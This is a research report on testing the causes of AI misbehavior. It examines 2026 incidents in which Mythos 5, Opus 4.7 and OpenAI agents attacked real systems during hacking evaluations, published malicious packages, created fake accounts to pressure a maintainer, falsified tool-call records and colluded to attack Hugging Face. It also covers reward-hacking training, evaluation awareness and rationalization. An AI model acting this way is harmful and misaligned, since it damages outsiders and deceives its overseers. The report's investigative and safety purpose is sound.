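| Mechanism and model | Trained to misbehave? | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harm left after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona feature, GPT-4o | Yes | Yes, though nine other features also work | Yes, for some kinds of misalignment | – |
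| Megalomania feature, Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Yes, from 17–28% to about 1% | Yes, above 30% | About 4–6% of the original |
| Gender-views feature, Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Not across all three kinds of training | Yes, 35% | – |
| Authorization direction, cheating models | Yes | Yes, by up to 45 points | Yes, by up to 52 points | – |
| "Desperate" vector, early Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Yes, from 22% to 0% | Yes, from 22% to 72% | None |
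| Decision direction, Gemma 3 12B | No | No | No | Nearly all |
| Evaluation awareness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | For good behavior: suppressing it raised harm from 0% to 8% | Not shown | – |
| Late MLPs, Qwen and Llama | No | Not shown for harm | Not shown for harm | – |

Even when researchers plant a cause of misbehavior through training, a plausible candidate mechanism can fail the tests, as the probe direction did in the cheating models. The training may also strengthen an existing mechanism rather than create a new one, as when fine-tuning made existing persona features more active. Confirming a planted cause therefore shows one way a model can come to misbehave, but the same behavior may have a different cause in a model that nobody trained to misbehave.

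Planted causes are more useful for checking the methods. Hua describes models that researchers trained to act differently in evaluations, so the researchers know in advance that recognizing a test changes the models' behavior. If suppressing evaluation awareness doesn't make such a model behave as it does outside evaluations, the same method's failure to change Claude's behavior would be little evidence that evaluation awareness has no effect on Claude.

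## Investigations of real incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI models attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Nobody had planted a cause for investigators to find. The investigators had the transcripts, an explanation from the model's own reasoning, and, in most cases, a working copy of the model.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. Each involved a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The evaluators told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's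 system, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. (Anthropic studied the fourth incident, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth.)

In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. This is a single-cause explanation, although the cause it proposes is a belief rather than a feature or direction. By September, the company thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and had run experiments to test the explanation.

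### Changing the evidence in front of Mythos 5

The main method was resampling. The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen step, edited the text before that step, and had the model continue from there many times. A language model then graded each continuation. When a continuation ran for several steps, a Claude model simulated the tool results.

These edits to the model's input can test whether the belief in a simulation was necessary or sufficient for the attack. If it was necessary, evidence that the target is real should stop the attack. If it was sufficient, evidence of a simulation should produce an attack in runs where the model would not otherwise have attacked. But an edit changes the belief only if the model accepts the new evidence, so the researchers also have to check what the model then says about its situation.

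Researchers tested Mythos 5 at two points in a transcript of nearly 1,900 actions. At action 67, the model was about to commit to publishing a package. Adding signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate details, raised the share of runs in which it reasoned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed near 45%. Adding signs of a simulation didn't change that second share much either. At action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, it acted outside the sandbox in roughly 74% to 89% of runs across conditions, and the evidence had no clear effect.

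At action 67, the model recognized that the target might be real in 88% of runs and went ahead in about 45%. It must therefore have done both in at least 33% of runs (0.45 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.33). This recognition was not enough to stop the model, and confidence that the target was simulated was not necessary for it to continue.

The model's belief that the target was fake may still have mattered, because the edits may have removed only part of it. At the end of the resampled runs, the researchers also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Across both points in the transcript combined, it said they might in 10% of unedited runs and 17% of runs with evidence of a real system, and the error bars overlapped. The model could acknowledge that a target might be real and still treat it as almost certainly fake.

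In a stronger edit, the researchers added one line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulated service. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it still tried to complete the task by looking for a simulated way to upload it. The original plan therefore seems to have required some doubt about whether the target was real.

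The position of the line may have mattered as well as its content. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped in 90% of runs. When one, two or three of the model's own turns came after the reminder, it stopped in 55%, 45% and 40% of runs, respectively. It never stopped without a reminder. The message about the live host was also in the most recent tool result, so its effect might fade in the same way.

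### Whether the belief came before the decision

A belief can't have caused a decision if the model adopted the belief afterward to justify its actions. To find out how Mythos 5's view developed, Anthropic paused the original transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this possibility most often shortly after it committed to uploading the package, in about 88% of answers around action 70. As it carried out the plan, the figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400.

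That order suggests rationalization, but the answers are an unreliable measure of belief. In the resampling experiment, only 10% of unedited runs from nearby points in the transcript contained an acknowledgment, which is hard to reconcile with 88%. Anthropic found that the wording of a question could change the answer. In one comparison, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and 13% otherwise.

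The researchers also showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted only 1% that way in its reasoning. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the system was real for the other 27%.

Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the evidence but interpreted it differently in context. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the copies lacked the earlier context, in which evaluators had said there was no internet access. A model given this statement should need more evidence to conclude that a website is real. But Mythos 5 mostly failed to change its view as contrary evidence accumulated.

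These results fit the explanation that pursuing the task caused both the attack and the model's claim that the target was simulated. The claim could then also have helped sustain the attack. The experiments don't show how much each contributed to the attack.

### The research model that stopped

The internal research model's behavior better supports the original explanation. Its assigned target shut down automatically partway through the exercise. While looking for the target, the model reached the public internet, tested whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model then attacked neighboring systems, but stopped when it recognized a real company's name.

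Anthropic resampled the model from this last point and counted how often it de-escalated within ten actions. In some runs, the researchers edited the evidence. In others, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue, a technique called *prefilling*.

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model de-escalated |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Real company's details replaced with fictional ones | 0% |
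| Reasoning started with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning started with a statement that the situation was real | 100% |
| Reasoning started with a statement that it was simulated | 0% |

The first two rows show that evidence of a real company was necessary but not sufficient for the model to stop in these tests. The model never stopped without this evidence, and it still continued in 94.5% of runs that included it. It would usually have continued from the same point in the original transcript, even though its decision to stop there appears to be a sensible response to new information.

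The last three rows test how the model's conclusion from the evidence affects its behavior. Starting the reasoning with "real" stopped every attack, while starting it with "simulated" eliminated the few cases of de-escalation. Both are best compared with the neutral opening, because prefilling alone may have raised de-escalation from 5.5% to 14%. The difference is still large against that baseline. At this point, what this model did depended largely on whether its reasoning treated the target as real.

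However, a prefill, like very strong steering, can put the model in a state it would seldom reach unaided. The experiment shows that the model would act on the conclusion that the target was real, but not why it so rarely reached that conclusion.

The model may have attacked partly because it had no approved way to give up. The researchers changed the instructions to let it end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, such as a broken environment. They resampled from the point at which the model found its target had shut down, and it abandoned the task within four turns in every run. The lack of an exit was therefore necessary for the attack in this test too, which is consistent with the belief also being necessary.

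Anthropic also replayed the period when the model was trying to determine whether the internet was real, this time showing the model only unambiguous evidence that it was. The model never tried to engage the real targets, but it always started searching for other targets that might be simulated. Correcting its belief about the internet prevented an attack on the original targets, but the model could still mistake the next real system it found for a simulation.

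Anthropic also doesn't know how well the 5.5% rate predicts what happens in longer runs. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, about half of all runs would stop within 120 actions. But if the same tendencies persist from one stretch to the next, some runs might never stop.

### A question of permission in Opus 4.7

The simulation explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.7. In its reasoning, the model described the company's website as real, and when asked directly, it said 89% of the time that the company was real. But it also said 75% of the time that it had authorization to access the system.

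The resampling results suggest that authorization was the more important factor. The unedited model engaged with the real site in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record that showed a years-old business left the rate at about 67%, so new information was not enough by itself to stop the model. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and a more forceful note in the user's turn lowered it to zero.

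The banner was especially effective against the more serious actions, such as changing data or trying to bypass a login, which fell from 20.8% to 2.1% of runs. By the earlier bounds, the probability of necessity for the missing banner is therefore at least 0.90 for these actions, ignoring sampling error. Most of the remaining contact was reading pages or data.

Without prompting, Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of resampled runs. When the researchers later asked who had granted permission, it always conceded that it had none. Considering permission could have prevented the attack, but most of its written reasoning contained no active "belief in authorization." A search for a feature that was strong just before the attack could miss this kind of cause, because the model failed to check for permission.

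Anthropic groups the incidents under two broader problems, *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*. Those descriptions cover several models but don't identify a common mechanism. The three models responded differently to the evidence, and an intervention that stopped one model had little effect on another.

### The UK institute's edited summaries

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, investigated a separate attack by Mythos 5 during AISI's own tests in July. The model submitted a malicious code change to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), internet access was deliberate in this case but a mistake in the incidents Anthropic assessed.

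*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's experiments with compaction summaries, which replace the earlier part of a transcript when it becomes too long for a model to process. The researchers edited a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, inserting up to 16 clarifications, such as statements that the maintainer was a real person and outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

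After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 correctly answered more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Changing what the model said about its target had little effect on what it did, as in Anthropic's tests at action 67. AISI had also replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in the summary before any of these experiments. The attacks still continued, so those words were not necessary for the model to continue from that point.

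The apparent difference between AISI's 3 attacks in 25 runs and Anthropic's rate of zero after an unambiguous notice is less informative. With 25 runs, AISI's 95% confidence interval extends from about 3% to 31%. AISI also followed the model for longer and counted preparation for an attack, while Anthropic's zero applies to one route for uploading a package. AISI's summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model was reading contradictory instructions. Removing the old plan from the summary would show how much the attack depended on it.

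Järviniemi and colleagues also found evidence of rationalization. In the runs with 16 clarifications, they questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers asked another model to judge whether the tool results supported a link between the maintainer and the exercise. The results supported a link in only 1 of 25 runs and were evidence against it in 18, so the change in Mythos 5's answers is unlikely to have come from the evidence it saw.

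### Simulated copies of the incidents

Both organizations also built new simulated exercises so they could test complete episodes instead of continuations of a transcript that already contained an attack. Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested in both sets of exercises, but the two organizations' results for newer models differ sharply.

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's exercise | Attempt to deliver malicious code in AISI's exercise |
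|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The two columns measure different things. Anthropic counted creating a fake identity or deceiving someone, whereas AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code. Anthropic's automated tester also tried to elicit misbehavior. Neither column shows how often to expect attacks in real use.

A simulated replica has a more basic problem, because a model that says its environment is fake is right. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm in Anthropic's exercise, it treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. This would happen whether the belief caused the attack or the model produced the belief to justify an attack it was already pursuing.

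Recognizing the purpose of a test can instead make a model less likely to attack. AISI found that newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and it couldn't tell whether they attacked less because they were better aligned or because they noticed the test. Steering against evaluation awareness, as Anthropic had done with earlier models, could help separate these explanations if it didn't also make the models less suspicious in general.

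### What the internal readings add

Anthropic also examined the internals of Mythos 5 and the research model, mainly with *natural language autoencoders*, the tools that produced the written descriptions of activations mentioned earlier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

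The reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. But a description that helps reconstruct an activation can still contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often had the right general theme but included made-up details, such as the name of a king who wasn't in the text. They also had no independent record of a model's beliefs to check the tool's output against.

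In the incident transcript, Anthropic found 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation. At 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text didn't. A second tool, the *template lens*, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word in ordinary text. Words expressing uncertainty, such as "perhaps", scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

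These readings were taken without intervening on the signals, so they don't show whether the signals affected what the model did. A "real" signal could also reflect the web page the model had just read instead of doubt about its own conclusion. The 19% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the same tool produces a "real" signal in simulated exercises.

The evidence that the models were knowingly rationalizing is weaker. The autoencoder gave a stable signal of rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic notes that the phrase "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe an answer that argues for continuing.

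For the research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 responses in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but continued its task. Anthropic found no reliable signal in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If this comparison used the other 15 responses to the same question, it has little power, because 15 responses would contain no signal about half the time even if the signal were equally common in both groups. Anthropic calls the white-box evidence weakly suggestive and inconclusive by itself.

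Its assessment reports no internal steering, patching or ablation, so none of its experiments tests a particular part of the model.

The autoencoder could help researchers design such a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" and changed the relevant words to fit "mouse". They reconstructed activations from both descriptions and steered the model along the difference, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

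An investigator could edit a description at action 67 from "simulated" to "real", steer the model along the resulting direction in its activations, and count the attacks. A patching experiment could copy activations from a run with the live-host notice into a run without it. Either experiment would need controls for general caution, since making the model more cautious overall might stop the attack without changing whether it thought the target was real.

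### Looking for a cause in training

Changing a model's training is another way to test a cause. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. It placed this version in a simplified simulation of another incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, never did.

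This tests whether the training is sufficient, and the result suggests that encouraging reward hacking can produce a model that carries out such an attack, at least when the necessary exploits are easy. The ordinary Opus 4.8 is a useful comparison, but a version with the same amount of unrelated extra training would be a better control. The result doesn't show that reward hacking caused the OpenAI incident, which involved different models with different training. It also doesn't explain Mythos 5's real attack, since Mythos 5 scored zero in this simulation.

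In a second experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through its training and continued training it with a wider set of alignment exercises, including tasks in which the right response was to accept failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests, compared with about 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the final training run, partly because it worried they made the model lazy. It now thinks this was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's misalignment.

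The experiment shows that different training could have reduced a tendency found in the incident. It doesn't show that this training would have prevented the real attack, because the researchers measured biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, and the exercises they added were broader than the ones they had originally left out.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them complete a task, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to test this. Anthropic, which had that information, found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. The decline counts against a simple version of the idea that training rewarded such reasoning, though the mild cases may not be a good guide to the severe reasoning in the incident. Anthropic did not find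 a single root cause.

### When investigators can't rerun the model

The investigation of the actual Hugging Face attack had to rely much more on records. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, worked on the case with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

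The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the exercise was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they wrote extensively about tricking the scorer. This evidence makes the motive plausible, but testing whether it was necessary would require rerunning the agents with solvable tasks, or telling them how the scorer worked, and seeing whether they still attacked.

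METR could not run this test on the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't query it either. METR could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% or so, but experiments on Sol wouldn't establish why a different model acted as it did. The causes of the behavior in training were outside the investigation's scope.

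An internal test requires the weights of the model involved, the exact transcript, and an environment in which to continue it. Investigators don't need their own copy of the weights if the company will run the interventions for them. Another model from the same company isn't a substitute. When Anthropic restarted different models from action 67 of Mythos 5's transcript, Opus 5 declined to continue in every run, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%.

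A transcript used for replay has to contain everything the model read and wrote, including its original reasoning. AISI found refusals in 15% to 45% of transcripts that contained summarized reasoning, and thinks these refusals came from the separate model that wrote the summaries. Replaying such a transcript would give the model words it never wrote. Most of the transcripts METR received had the original reasoning but were missing small amounts of activity, often because the agents' software containers had been reset.

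About 7% of METR's transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, so the command shown could differ from the one the computer ran. The transcripts still recorded the output the agent saw, so researchers could use them to test the agent's next decision. But they would be unreliable for rebuilding the computer's state, which researchers would need to let the agent continue for many steps.

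The saved text may be enough to test a single decision. For longer tests, Anthropic and AISI used other models to imitate the tools, but those models can make mistakes that reveal the simulation. An incident with hundreds of agents is harder still to test, because removing a mechanism from one agent may change its messages and therefore what all the others do. Investigators could first keep the other agents' messages fixed to test one agent's choice, then rerun the whole group to learn whether the attack would still have happened.

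The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper, preferably independent, investigation. Investigators could test a mechanism inside the model only if those records included a recoverable copy of it. Restricting a dangerous model after an attack is sensible, but investigators also need a secure way to run it again.
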